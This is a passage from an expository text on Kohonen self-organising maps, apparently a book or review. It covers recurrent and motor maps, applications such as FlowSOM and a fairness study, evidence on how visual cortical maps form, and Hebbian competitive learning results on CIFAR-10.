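The basic map treats every input separately, so it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" if it receives one word at a time. Recurrent maps add a memory of earlier inputs. In the temporal Kohonen map, which Geoffrey Chappell and John Taylor introduced in 1993, each unit keeps a running total of its mismatches:

$$V_i(t) = \lambda V_i(t-1) + \lVert x(t) - m_i \rVert^2$$

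The unit with the smallest total wins. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes older mismatches count for less.

Suppose $\lambda$ is ½ and the inputs are single numbers. After a 1 followed by a 0, the best possible weight is (0 + ½ × 1) / 1.5, or ⅓. After a 0 followed by a 1, it is ⅔, so different units win for the two orders. But a steady input of ⅓ also selects the unit with weight ⅓, so the map cannot distinguish a sequence from a steady input equal to the sequence's weighted average.

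Thomas Voegtlin's recursive SOM, from 2002, largely avoids this confusion. Each unit has a second weight vector $c_i$, which it compares with the activity $y$ of the whole map one step earlier:

$$D_i(t) = \alpha\lVert x(t) - m_i \rVert^2 + \beta\lVert y(t-1) - c_i \rVert^2$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the present input and the past matter. Because the map's activity at each step depends on its activity at the step before, a unit can learn to represent a particular recent sequence, such as a letter that follows certain other letters. The memory fades with time. The rule is also less local, because it involves a comparison with the whole map's past activity. A recurrent map can show which sequence has just occurred, but a separate component must decide how to respond.

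### DISCERN, a system that read stories

Risto Miikkulainen's DISCERN, described in his 1993 book, combined maps with such components. It read short stories about routine events, such as restaurant visits, shopping trips and journeys, and could then retell them in full and answer questions about them. If a story mentioned only that a man ordered lobster and left a large tip, DISCERN could infer that he ate the lobster and enjoyed it, because that was what usually happened in its training stories.

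DISCERN used maps for its lexicon and its memory for stories. The lexicon had one map for the written forms of words and another for their meanings. When a word and its meaning occurred together, a Hebbian rule strengthened the connections between the active units on the two maps. Activity on either map could then trigger activity at the matching place on the other. The story memory was a hierarchy of maps. The top level sorted stories by general type, such as restaurant visits, the next by variety, such as fast food or fine dining, and the lowest by details such as who ate what.

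Separate backpropagation networks parsed sentences, combined them into stories, generated text and produced answers, and all of them learned from examples with known correct outputs. Miikkulainen also used backpropagation to learn the vectors for word meanings, letting the errors change these vectors as well as the network's weights. The map arranged the words in the lexicon by self-organisation, but a supervised process had already determined which words were similar.

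DISCERN is still one of the most ambitious uses of self-organising maps in language. It showed that maps can work as an orderly memory inside a system that understands simple stories, but its inferences came from trained networks and from stories that followed a few fixed scripts.

### Controlling a robot arm

To control movement, a map has to produce an output. Ritter and colleagues extended Kohonen's model into "motor maps", in which each unit stores an output as well as a weight vector. They applied the idea to balancing a pole, controlling eye movements and guiding a simulated robot arm to a target in view of two cameras.

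Each camera gave the target's position in its image as two numbers, so the input $x$ had four. The arm had three joints, and the map was a three-dimensional grid of a few hundred units because the targets lay in three-dimensional space. Each unit stored a set of joint angles $\theta_i$, which should bring the hand to the place that the unit represented, and a matrix $A_i$, which described how to change the angles for targets nearby. The winner $c$ set the angles to

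$$\theta = \theta_c + A_c\,(x - m_c)$$

The matrix let a small number of units cover the whole workspace, since a unit did not have to lie exactly at the target. After the first movement, the cameras measured the hand's position $v$, and the arm made a correction of $A_c(x - v)$.

Kohonen's rule adjusted the weight vectors $m_i$ using the target positions alone. The angles and matrices needed error correction, because the camera images don't show which joint angles reach a given point. The program compared where the hand went with where it should have gone, and used the difference to adjust the angles and matrices in the winner and its neighbours. The neighbours could share the correction because nearby targets need similar movements, and Ritter and colleagues found that this sharing made learning converge better.

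In the simulation, the positioning error fell to about 0.3% of the size of the workspace. The arm learned without labels or a human teacher, but it still needed an error signal, which its own cameras supplied. The map divided the problem into small regions in which a simple linear formula was accurate enough. Ritter and colleagues describe the network as a "look-up table".

Their pole-balancing experiments included a version they called unsupervised. The system tried random variations and kept those that improved a reward, without a teacher providing the correct force. Researchers would now call this reinforcement learning, which still requires feedback on success.

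### Scientific uses today

Research on the map itself has declined, and Räty writes in *Speaking in Code* that methods such as deep learning have replaced it as a research subject. But its practical use kept growing for a long time. Kohonen's group counted 7,768 scientific publications on SOMs by the end of 2005, and in 2013 Kohonen put the total at over 10,000. The main uses were data exploration, industrial monitoring, biomedicine and finance.

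Biologists use SOMs to sort cells. An instrument measures the amounts of perhaps a dozen to 40 proteins on each of many thousands of cells. A program called FlowSOM, introduced in 2015, trains a map, typically of 10 × 10 units, on the results and then groups the units into larger clusters. Biologists choose which proteins to measure and decide which cell type each cluster represents. In 2016 Lukas Weber and Mark Robinson compared the results of 18 methods with experts' manual sorting, and found that FlowSOM was among the most accurate and was extremely fast.

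SOMs can also suggest new categories. About 8% of human DNA consists of remnants of ancient viral infections, and their classification is incomplete. Merja Oja and colleagues mapped 3,661 of these sequences, using a standard program to measure the distances between them. According to Kohonen, the map largely reproduced the known families, revealed a new group of sequences, and suggested that two known families might have a common origin. Such suggestions are a scientific contribution, but biologists need other evidence to confirm them.

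Climate scientists similarly use maps to sort daily weather or ocean conditions into a few typical patterns, like the seasonal patterns off the Spanish coast described earlier. In medicine, the largest recent example is Amos's map of 26.9 million articles, with about 26 articles per unit. Its inputs were subject headings already assigned to the articles, so they contained much existing knowledge about the topics.

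### Can a map reveal what its users left out?

Organisations sometimes remove age, income or other sensitive information from their data, hoping to treat people equally. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, tested whether such attributes would reappear in a map trained without them. They used answers from five countries to 22 World Values Survey questions on ethics, and US census records of 27,024 people. They also removed any census column that had a correlation above 0.3 with the withheld attribute.

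They compared their method, SOMtime, with PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and two other techniques. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that people appear in exactly the order of their age or income and 0 means no relationship. For the other techniques, it shows the best result from either of two scoring methods.

| Data | Withheld attribute | SOMtime | Best other technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Age | 0.85 | 0.44 |
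| Germany | Age | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Romania | Age | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| China | Age | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| United States | Age | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| US census | Age | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| US census | Income | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| US census | Capital gains | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Such correlations matter to anyone who uses the map's output to make decisions. Bingham and colleagues proved that if a score has correlation $r$ with membership in one of two equal-sized groups, the groups' average scores differ by $2r$ standard deviations. A correlation of 0.8 therefore means a gap of 1.6 standard deviations, even though no one used the attribute in training.

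However, SOMtime's figures are based on the distance between each person's answers and their winner's weight vector, not on positions on the grid. This distance normally measures how badly the map fits a person. PCA and autoencoders (networks that compress data and then reconstruct it) have a similar measure, reconstruction error, but Bingham and colleagues scored them only on positions. The comparison therefore does not show that the map's topographic order caused the advantage. In a further test, they recovered the correct order of the age groups in Canada, Germany and Romania by tracing a path through the map, but each step of the path led to a higher value of the same distance.

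The settings also make global order doubtful. For the 4,018 Canadians, the map had about 195,000 units, or 48 per person, whereas Kohonen's rule of thumb was 50 inputs per unit. The neighbourhood radius was 0.7 grid steps on a grid more than 440 units wide, where Kohonen would have started with a radius of over 200. A neighbourhood this narrow is unlikely to order the whole map from a random start in a reasonable time.

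The census results are also hard to reconcile with each other. A single score can have a rank correlation of 0.83 with age and 0.69 with income only if the rank correlation between age and income is at least 0.17 in size. Bingham and colleagues report −0.11, without saying whether this is a rank correlation. Another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures. Several other techniques in the table also picked up some information about age, which is good support for the more general point that the remaining columns can still reveal information about a column removed from the data.

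## Does the brain form its cortical maps in this way?

Kohonen's idea is easiest to test in the primary visual cortex, because researchers can record its maps in living animals and compare them with a model's. In the early 1990s Kohonen's map did well in such comparisons. But quite different models can produce the same patterns, and much of the cortex's structure is in place before an animal first opens its eyes.

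### Three maps on one sheet

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes, relayed through the thalamus. V1 contains a map of the visual field, and cells within the map also differ in which eye they respond to more strongly and in the angle of the edges they respond to.

*Mutual Consistency of Multiple Visual Feature Maps Constrains Combined Map Topology* (Liu and Robinson, 2021) summarises the measurements. Cells that prefer the left eye and cells that prefer the right eye form alternating stripes, like the ridges of a fingerprint. The stripes are about 0.4 mm wide in macaque monkeys and 0.8 to 1.2 mm wide in humans. A piece of cortex one or two millimetres across contains cells for both eyes and for every angle.

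The preferred angle mostly changes smoothly across the surface, but at certain points, called pinwheels, all the angles meet. Around each pinwheel, the preferred angle turns through 180°, which is a full cycle because a bar looks the same after half a turn. The angle increases clockwise around some pinwheels and anticlockwise around others. Most pinwheels lie near the middle of an eye stripe, and lines of equal angle usually cross the borders between stripes almost at right angles.

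### Kohonen's map with five features

Obermayer, Ritter and Schulten (1990), in *Development and Spatial Structure of Cortical Feature Maps*, treated this arrangement as the result of fitting many features onto a flat sheet, so that cells with similar preferences end up close together. In the five-feature version of their model, each input is a vector

$$v = (x,\; y,\; q\cos 2\varphi,\; q\sin 2\varphi,\; e)$$

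where $x$ and $y$ give a position in the visual field, $\varphi$ is an angle, $q$ is the strength of the preference for that angle, and $e$ runs from one eye to the other. Doubling the angle gives 0° and 180° the same code, as they should have.

The sheet spreads out over the two positions, which vary most, and folds to cover the other three features, like the sheet in the tall box described earlier. The folds in $e$ appear on the sheet as eye stripes. The two numbers that encode the angle vary smoothly, and each is zero along certain lines. Pinwheels form where a line for one number crosses a line for the other. At the crossing $q$ is zero, and every angle occurs around it. Real cells near pinwheel centres do have weak orientation preferences.

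The model also explains the right angles. The weight vectors of neighbouring units are all roughly the same distance apart, so where one feature changes quickly in some direction, the others must change slowly in that direction. The preferred angle therefore tends to change along the eye stripes, while eye preference changes across them. Pinwheels, where the preferred angle changes fastest, lie in the middle of the stripes, where eye preference hardly changes.

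In *A comparison between a neural network model for the formation of brain maps...*, Obermayer, Schulten and Blasdel tested the model against optical recordings from four adult macaques. The recordings contained 359 pinwheels of one kind and 354 of the other, at a density of 5.5 per square millimetre. Preferred angles repeated about every 0.71 mm in all directions, but the pattern was orderly only over distances of about 0.8 mm.

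A map of 512 × 512 units reproduced the pinwheels, the regions of parallel bands between them, and how both were arranged relative to the eye stripes. It also quantitatively matched the power spectrum, which shows how strongly the pattern repeats at each spacing, and the correlation between preferred angles at different distances. In the macaques, this correlation was lowest at about 0.3 mm, where the angles tended to be perpendicular.

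Obermayer and colleagues rescaled distances before making these comparisons, so the match is in the pattern's shape, not its size in millimetres. They also started the simulation with the positions already in order, so it did not test whether a disordered sheet could develop that order. Because they supplied angle and eye preference as inputs, the model explains how cells with those preferences might be arranged, but not how a cell comes to prefer an edge at 30°.

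### Fourteen models compared

Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten extended the test to 14 models in *A Critical Comparison of Models for Orientation and Ocular Dominance Columns*. Two versions of Kohonen's map were among the four best. The others were a model by Nicholas Swindale, which describes the finished pattern, and the elastic net of Richard Durbin and Graeme Mitchison. In an elastic net, each input pulls on all the units with nearby weight vectors, and spring-like forces between neighbouring units keep the sheet smooth. Unlike Kohonen's map, it has no single winner, but both methods spread units over the inputs while keeping neighbours similar.

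Models by Linsker and Kenneth Miller, in which cells learn from correlations between their input fibres, did worse. Miller's produced too few regions of parallel bands, and Erwin and colleagues could not find settings that gave realistic angle maps and eye stripes at the same time.

The best models also had faults. In the elastic net and one version of Kohonen's map, angle and eye preference were more closely linked than they are in macaque cortex. In macaques, the eye stripes and the bands of equal angle each tend to run in a favoured direction, and the two directions are roughly perpendicular. In Kohonen's map, the two directions were parallel unless each feature had its own neighbourhood function, which Erwin and colleagues considered an unsatisfactory remedy.

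They hoped someone would combine the realistic layouts of the competitive models with the more realistic cells in Linsker's and Miller's. Miikkulainen, James Bednar and colleagues did much of this in a family of models described in their 2005 book *Computational Maps in the Visual Cortex*. Each unit receives input from a patch of a simulated retina and has adjustable connections to other units, which excite at short range and inhibit at longer range. After an image appears, the units influence one another for several rounds until the activity settles into patches. A Hebbian rule then adjusts all the connections while keeping their total strengths fixed. Edge preferences, the map and the connections within the sheet develop together, without a separate step to pick a winning unit. But the standard version still shrinks the range of excitation on a schedule the designer sets.

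These comparisons mostly concern the finished pattern. Erwin and colleagues noted that stricter tests would observe maps as they form and vary the conditions.

### Changing the input

In the 1960s Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months. Afterwards, nearly all the V1 cells they recorded responded only to the eye that had stayed open, and the kittens saw very poorly with the other. The same treatment had far less effect on adult cats. We would expect these results if inputs compete for cells and connections change most easily early in life.

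Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, dispute the common description of this result as one eye "taking over" the other's territory. Many V1 cells respond to both eyes from the start, so the open eye needed only to strengthen connections it already had. More generally, they argue that experience adjusts existing circuits but never gives a piece of cortex a new kind of computation. This objection does little to undermine Kohonen's learning rule, because units in his map also learn only by changing the strengths of existing connections. It does count against the idea that any patch of cortex could learn anything, because real cells receive only some inputs.

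Experience can also alter how two maps fit together. *Sensory experience modifies feature map relationships in visual cortex* (2016) reports that raising cats so that each eye saw different edge angles changed the relationship between pinwheels and eye stripes. More cells than usual preferred the angles the cats had seen, much as more units in a trained map respond to frequent inputs.

Some of the best-known evidence that cortical maps can change in adults comes from touch, though it is now disputed. *Multi-scale metrics and self-organizing maps* (Wilson, 2018) summarises the classic findings. After a monkey lost a finger, the cortex that had served it gradually began to respond to the adjacent fingers. In string players, the cortical area for the fingering hand was larger than usual, especially in those who had started young. The changes after losing a finger were small, and researchers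 at first thought that maps could shift by no more than two millimetres. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes later work on monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm, in which the face's area extended 10 to 14 mm into the arm's.

In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), Schone, Maimon-Mor, Makin and colleagues looked for such a change in people. They scanned three adults twice before an arm amputation and repeatedly afterwards, for up to five years. The participants moved their lips and tried to move their missing fingers. The brain area for the lips did not spread into the area for the hand. A classifier trained on brain activity from before the operation still identified which missing finger a participant was trying to move, with accuracies of 90%, 67% and 89% at the final scans.

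Three people are a small sample, but following the same people over time avoids a weakness of earlier studies, which compared amputees with other people. Those studies also usually tested only the remaining body parts, so they could not detect a surviving map of the missing hand.

If Kohonen's map kept learning after it lost all input from the hand, the hand's units would stop winning. Their weights would still change whenever a neighbouring unit won, so they would slowly come to represent the neighbouring body parts. A map that had finished training would not change. The amputees' stable maps resemble this second case, although attempts to move the missing fingers still activated the hand areas. The result therefore casts doubt on large-scale change in adults but provides little evidence about how the map formed in childhood. Schone and colleagues note that other researchers have observed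 remapping in child amputees.

Mriganka Sur's group operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the retina grew into the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound, which relayed their signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex contained a map of edge angles, and its long connections resembled those of V1. The surgeons had not touched the cortex, so the new input must have caused these changes.

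In a follow-up study, rerouted ferrets could tell lights from sounds using mainly the new pathway. They could no longer detect the lights after researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, so that cortex had helped them to see. But the task required them only to notice a light, and Makin and Krakauer point out that it did not test whether the ferrets could use the new map to recognise angles. Makin and Krakauer also attribute the result to the similar basic circuits of auditory and visual cortex, and leave open whether rewiring would work in an area such as the prefrontal cortex. The experiment shows that the input can determine which features a map represents, at least in cortex with suitable circuits.

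### Before the eyes open

Genes lay out the broad plan of the cortex. Early in development the cortical sheet looks much the same throughout. Chemical signals, some in opposing gradients, then mark out regions that become visual, auditory and touch areas. Nerve fibres also follow chemical cues towards their targets, as Sperry proposed, but *Neural 'Bubble' Dynamics Revisited* describes the resulting maps as rather crude. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* explains that nerve activity helps to form the finer structure, such as the eye stripes.

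Much of this activity does not come from seeing. Ringach (2007), in *On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex*, notes that the basic maps of V1 exist before normal visual experience. Ferrets are convenient for studying this period because their eyes stay closed for about a month after birth. Before their eyes open, spontaneous activity appears in V1 in regularly spaced patches, and places that are active together tend to share a preferred angle later.

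In *Self-organization of modular activity in immature cortical networks*, Mulholland, Kaschube and Smith (2024) tested where the patches come from. They gave cortical cells in young ferrets a light-sensitive protein and shone an even light on V1. The cells responded in patches about 0.82 mm apart, a spacing the light could not have produced. The patches changed place from trial to trial, which is evidence against a fixed scaffold of connections. They were just as distinct after the researchers silenced the relay in the thalamus, but disappeared when a drug blocked excitatory connections within the cortex.

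Von der Malsburg and Kohonen both assumed that short-range excitation and longer-range inhibition would turn uniform input into separate patches of activity, and this result is some of the most direct evidence that young cortex does this. When Mulholland and colleagues shone patterned light instead, the average response shifted towards the pattern. Repeated input could therefore influence which cells become active together, and so which connections Hebb's rule strengthens. However, the experiment measured responses lasting seconds and did not follow the learning that would turn them into a lasting map.

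The wiring behind the effect is also uncertain, because in most measurements inhibitory connections reach no farther than excitatory ones. In models, excitatory cells can still suppress distant cells indirectly, by quickly activating inhibitory cells near those distant cells.

*Common modular architecture across diverse cortical areas in early development* (2024) reports similar patches in the visual, auditory, touch and prefrontal cortex of ferrets one to two weeks before their eyes and ears open. The prefrontal cortex therefore shares at least this property with the sensory areas. This bears on Makin and Krakauer's open question, but it does not show that rerouted vision would work in the prefrontal cortex.

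Young cortex has many active patches at once, the condition that led to pinches in Kohonen's simulations. Distant places in V1 come to respond to the same edge angles, which recur every millimetre or so. But V1's map of positions stays in order, presumably because chemical cues have already brought each fibre to roughly the right place.

### Do retinal waves count as self-organisation?

Before an animal can see, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina. In mice, they begin before birth and pass about once a minute during the first week after it, according to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* (2025). The waves help refine maps of position and separate the inputs of the two eyes.

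A retinal wave makes neighbouring cells fire together and distant ones fire at different times. Willshaw and von der Malsburg's model requires this kind of input, because it uses moving spots of activity to reproduce the layout of one sheet of cells in another. The two eyes also produce their waves independently, so fibres from the same eye fire together more often than fibres from different eyes. Through competition, this difference can lead the fibres to separate by eye.

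Learning from waves involves no labels or overall error, so it is self-organisation in two of the senses distinguished at the start. But it is not learning from the outside world, because the retina produces the waves and genes largely determine how the retina develops. *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* (Griswold and Van Hooser, 2025) describes this stage as depending on activity but not on experience. Vision refines the circuits later, but opening ferrets' eyes too early makes V1 develop abnormally, as the paper's title indicates.

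Retinal waves therefore support the idea that local competition builds maps, but they weaken the case that the maps come from sensory experience. Waves can train the cortex to map the retina as a continuous sheet because the retina's cells are physically arranged in one. Kohonen hoped that maps of concepts would form by the same process, but the example does not extend that far, because concepts have no such sheet to generate the right input in advance.

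Some orderly maps seem not to need waves. The mouse retina has a map of edge angles, and *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* (2024) found it intact both in mice with greatly reduced early waves and in mice raised in the dark. But the same reduction in waves disturbs the angle map in the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain. So a smooth map does not prove that activity organised it, even for one feature in one species.

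### Edge detection without a map

Mice and rats have V1 cells that respond to edges at particular angles, but cells with different preferences are mixed together in a "salt and pepper" arrangement. Ibbotson and Jung (2020), in *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex*, contrast rodents and rabbits with cats, ferrets and primates, whose cells are grouped into columns by preference. If V1 always organised itself as Kohonen's map does, rodents should have smooth maps too.

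The mixture has some spatial order. Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, found that nearby cells in mice have slightly more similar preferences than distant ones. Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025), in *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, recorded thousands of cells in each of nine mice and found clusters of cells that preferred the eye on their own side of the head. The clusters were about 0.16 mm across and extended through several layers of cortex. They largely disappeared when the researchers randomly swapped the eye preferences of cells a short distance apart in the data, so the boundary of the region that receives input from both eyes could not explain them.

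These results make rodents look less like an exception for eye preference, but mice still have no smooth map of edge angles in V1, and they can detect edges without one. Pinwheels therefore cannot be necessary for cells to become selective for edge angle, and a theory of how the map forms does not necessarily explain how animals see.

In *A theory of cortical map formation in the visual brain*, Najafian, Koch and colleagues (2022) explain the difference between species' maps by how densely fibres from the thalamus sample the visual field. When more fibres sample each point, a larger area of cortex represents it, which leaves room for different kinds of fibre to separate into groups. On this account, a mouse and a cat could share the same basic mechanism but develop very different maps.

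### Many models, one pattern

Pinwheel layouts are similar in distantly related animals. Researchers compare them by counting the pinwheels in a square whose side is the distance between neighbouring columns with the same preferred angle. Some models of how the angle map and the cortex's internal connections develop together predict an average close to π (3.14). The average is close to this in tree shrews, ferrets and galagos (small African primates), and it is 3.09 in cats. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* (2022) reports 2.62 for a wallaby, and Obermayer and colleagues' macaque figures work out at about 2.8.

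*Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture* argues that this design probably evolved separately in carnivores and in the group that includes primates. Evolution seems more likely to have arrived twice at a simple pattern-forming rule than at the same detailed blueprint. But we can't tell from the numbers whether that rule was Kohonen's or a different one.

Ringach proposed a very different source, the spacing of cells in the retina. Some retinal cells respond to light and others to darkness, and each kind forms a fairly regular grid. A V1 cell that receives input from two neighbouring retinal cells, one of each kind, will prefer edges at right angles to the line between them. Nearby V1 cells draw on the same few retinal cells, so they prefer similar angles. The map then follows from the layout of the retina and a simple wiring rule, without any competition. Sadeh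 and Rotter (2013), in *Statistics and geometry of orientation selectivity in primary visual cortex*, similarly obtained maps like those of cats and monkeys from clusters of thalamic fibres.

Mulholland and colleagues found that ferret cortex produced patches even when the thalamus was silenced, which counts against the strongest version of this view. But fibres from the retina could still determine which angle each patch comes to prefer, so the two accounts could each explain part of the map.

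Models that learn from images suggest other ways the maps could form. Osindero (2004), in *Contrastive Topographic Models*, reproduced many features of V1's maps by fitting a statistical model to natural images. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) reports pinwheels for direction of motion in a deep network trained to distinguish inputs while keeping neighbouring units alike. Like Kohonen's map, these models require neighbours to be similar and the sheet to cover all the features. These two requirements may be enough to produce much of the pattern, whatever process enforces them.

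A good fit is therefore weak evidence for Kohonen's particular rule. Experiments that interfere with development can better distinguish between the models, because the models predict different outcomes when the thalamus is silenced, the waves are altered or one eye is closed.

### Why have maps at all?

Many neuroscientists explain cortical maps as a way to keep wiring short. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, and signals take time to travel along them. If cells with similar preferences need to exchange signals, placing them close together reduces the length of fibre needed.

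A row of eight cells, spaced one step apart, might contain four that prefer vertical edges and four that prefer horizontal ones. If each cell connects only to the other three with the same preference, the connections have a total length of 20 steps when the two kinds form separate blocks and 40 when they alternate. If every cell connects to every other cell, the total is 84 in any order, so grouping the cells by preference does not shorten the connections.

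Whether a map saves wire depends on which cells connect. Alexei Koulakov and Dmitri Chklovskii showed in 2001 that parallel bands, pinwheels and a salt-and-pepper mixture each use the least wire under different connection rules. This could explain why layouts differ between species, but only if their connections differ correspondingly. Ho Ko and colleagues found in 2011 that mouse V1 cells with similar preferences connect to each other more often than other cells do, so a map should save some wire in mice too, though the saving may be too small to matter in such a small cortex.

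The wiring argument explains why evolution might favour maps, but not how an individual animal builds one. Kohonen's rule does not use connection length, but it could still produce a layout that saves wire because it places similar units together.

Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams have suggested that such structures may have no function at all. *Cortical Maps* (Swindale and Goodhill, 2022) lists this possibility among the field's open questions. Some of the evidence comes from squirrel monkeys, in which Adams and Horton found that some animals had clear eye stripes and others hardly any, with no known difference in how well they saw. On this view, the stripes are a by-product of neighbouring cells influencing each other as they learn. Kohonen's map could then be a good account of how the stripes form and still explain very little about what the visual cortex can do.

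## Can stacked layers of local competition learn to recognise objects?

An object-recognition system should identify a dog in a photograph whether it is near or far, in sun or shade, and facing left or right. Units tuned to edges are not enough for this, so researchers have tried stacking layers of competing units, training each layer on the output of the one below without labels or an overall error. On small photographs, such networks now come within a few percentage points of similar-sized networks trained by backpropagation, but they are still far behind on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection.

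### Why raw images defeat a map

A small example supports Kohonen's warning that raw pixels make poor inputs. If a white vertical line one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right in a black 32 × 32 pixel image, 32 pixels turn black and 32 turn white. With black counted as 0 and white as 1, the squared distance between the two images is 64. The squared distance from the original to a completely black image is only 32. A SOM would therefore treat the original as more similar to the black image than to the one with the shifted line.

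A representation is invariant to a change if the change does not affect it. Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a unit that always gives the same response is invariant to everything. Object recognition is harder because it requires ignoring position, size and lighting while still responding to the differences between a dog and a cat, which may affect fewer pixels.

One remedy is to have another network extract features first. Khacef, Rodriguez and Miramond (2020), in *Improving Self-Organizing Maps with Unsupervised Feature Extraction*, improved a map's classification accuracy by 6.09% this way. They tried features from a network trained by backpropagation to compress and rebuild images, and from simulated spiking neurons with a local learning rule. In both cases, the other network has to solve much of the invariance problem before the map receives its input.

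### The adaptive-subspace map

In the 1990s Kohonen developed the adaptive-subspace SOM, a map that could learn some invariances itself. Each unit holds a few vectors instead of one, and these define a subspace, the set of all their weighted sums. The unit whose subspace lies closest to the input is the best match. Learning rotates the vectors to reduce that distance.

A striped pattern shows why this helps. Let brightness vary across a patch of the image as a wave, $\sin kz$, where $z$ is the position. Shifting the wave sideways by an angle $\varphi$ gives

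$$\sin(kz+\varphi) = \cos\varphi\,\sin kz + \sin\varphi\,\cos kz$$

An ordinary unit with the weight vector $\sin kz$ matches the unshifted wave perfectly. After a shift of half a wavelength, the wave becomes $-\sin kz$, which is the worst possible match. A unit with the two vectors $\sin kz$ and $\cos kz$ matches the wave perfectly at every shift, because the formula expresses the shifted wave as a weighted sum of the two. Changing the contrast only rescales the sum, so the match remains perfect.

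To train such a unit, the program presents the same pattern in several positions, so something outside the map must establish which inputs are versions of the same pattern. An animal could use timing for this, since successive glimpses usually show the same object. VisNet, a model of the brain's object-recognition pathway, originally used this idea. Its units kept a trace of their recent activity, so successive views of an object strengthened connections to the same units.

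Kohonen intended these units as filters for local features, and they do not extend easily to whole objects. For example, a unit that recognises a single white dot at any pixel needs a subspace containing an image of the dot at every position. Weighted sums of those images can produce any image, so the subspace contains all images and the unit cannot distinguish the dot from anything else.

### One winner or many features

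Even with good features, a map of $N$ units in which only the winner counts divides all possible inputs into $N$ regions and describes every input in a region the same way. This is a local code. In a distributed code, many units are active together and each stands for one feature, so $N$ independent yes-or-no features can distinguish up to $2^N$ cases.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no factors describe a scene, such as whether it is indoors, whether it contains an animal and whether the light comes from the left. Twenty feature units, one for each factor, can represent all $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. A winner-take-all map needs a separate unit for each combination, which is the same number of units as Amos's map of medical articles had. A map of 1,024 units could record at most ten of the factors.

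Learning is harder too. If all combinations are equally likely, each factor will be present in about 50,000 of 100,000 training scenes, but about 91% of the combinations will never appear. A network with a unit for each factor can describe a new combination correctly because every factor appeared in training, but a winner-take-all map has to assign it to a unit trained on other combinations. Many combinations never occur in real scenes, which reduces the number of units a map needs, but the difference remains large.

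Splitting the competition into groups reduces the number of units needed. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) describes a method by Luis Sá-Couto and Andreas Wichert in which each group of units receives one region of the image and learns a few typical patterns there. One unit wins in each group, and the winners together form the code. A network with $G$ groups of $K$ units has $GK$ units and can produce $K^G$ codes, so 20 groups of two could in principle distinguish all the combinations above with 40 units. In practice, each factor must appear in its own region, as a lamp in the corner does but the time of day does not.

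### Soft competition and convolution

Another approach is to let several units share each input. In SoftHebb, an algorithm for stacked layers of competing units, unit $k$ receives the share

$$y_k = \frac{e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{u_l/\tau}}$$

where $u_k$ is its weighted input and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strict the competition is. If three units have inputs of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.1, the first takes more than 99.99%, which is practically winner-take-all.

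The weight from input $x_i$ then changes by

$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\, y_k\,(x_i - u_k w_{ik})$$

with $\eta$ as the learning rate. This closely resembles Kohonen's rule, and the second term similarly stops the weights from growing without limit. But a unit's share depends only on how well it matches the input. The units have no grid and no neighbours, so the layer does not form a map.

The shares always add up to one, so they would still make a poor distributed code. Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) therefore used them only for learning in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*. Each unit passes on to the next layer the amount by which its input exceeds the layer's average, raised to a power. This lets many units be active at once.

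Their network is also convolutional, so the same set of units examines every small patch of the image. If a dog moves to the right, the same responses appear further to the right. The network then pools neighbouring positions, which halves the resolution and makes small shifts matter less. Convolution also eases the limit on local codes, because a small patch contains far fewer combinations of features than a whole scene. However, the designer has built in the tolerance to shifts, so the units don't have to learn it. Units at different places in the brain also cannot share weights, although Journé and colleagues cite work showing that plausible local rules can make their weights similar.

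### Results on small photographs

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and aeroplanes. Researchers train the layers without labels, then train a readout, usually a linear probe, with labels. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A 152-layer network trained by backpropagation had reached 99.4% by 2020, so local methods do not compete for records and are more usefully compared with backpropagation in a network of similar size.

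Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, used a single layer of 2,000 units, each connected to every pixel. For each image, their program ranked the units by response, then moved the winner's weights towards the image and those of one runner-up, such as the second-placed unit, away from it. The network misclassified 1.52% of handwritten digits, about the same as a network of equal size trained by backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 it classified 50.8% of images correctly, compared with 55.3% for backpropagation.

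Krotov and Hopfield proposed training further layers in the same way, but stacking did not work well at first. When Journé and colleagues applied SoftHebb to CIFAR-10 in a fully connected network, one layer reached 43.9% accuracy and two layers only 32.9%. Even in 2026, *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* gave a range of 41% to 58% for brain-inspired rules in networks without convolution.

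Convolution made stacking more successful. Guérin and colleagues describe a decade of SOM research aimed mostly at better clustering and visualisation, but a few groups built deep versions. *On filter design in deep convolutional neural network* (2024) lists several. In a typical design, maps process patches of the image, and the positions of the winning units become the input to the next layer of maps. In 2019, Bonifaz Stuhr and Jürgen Brauer used the SOM's competitive procedure to train the layers of a convolutional network. It classified 73.7% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, but only 14.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

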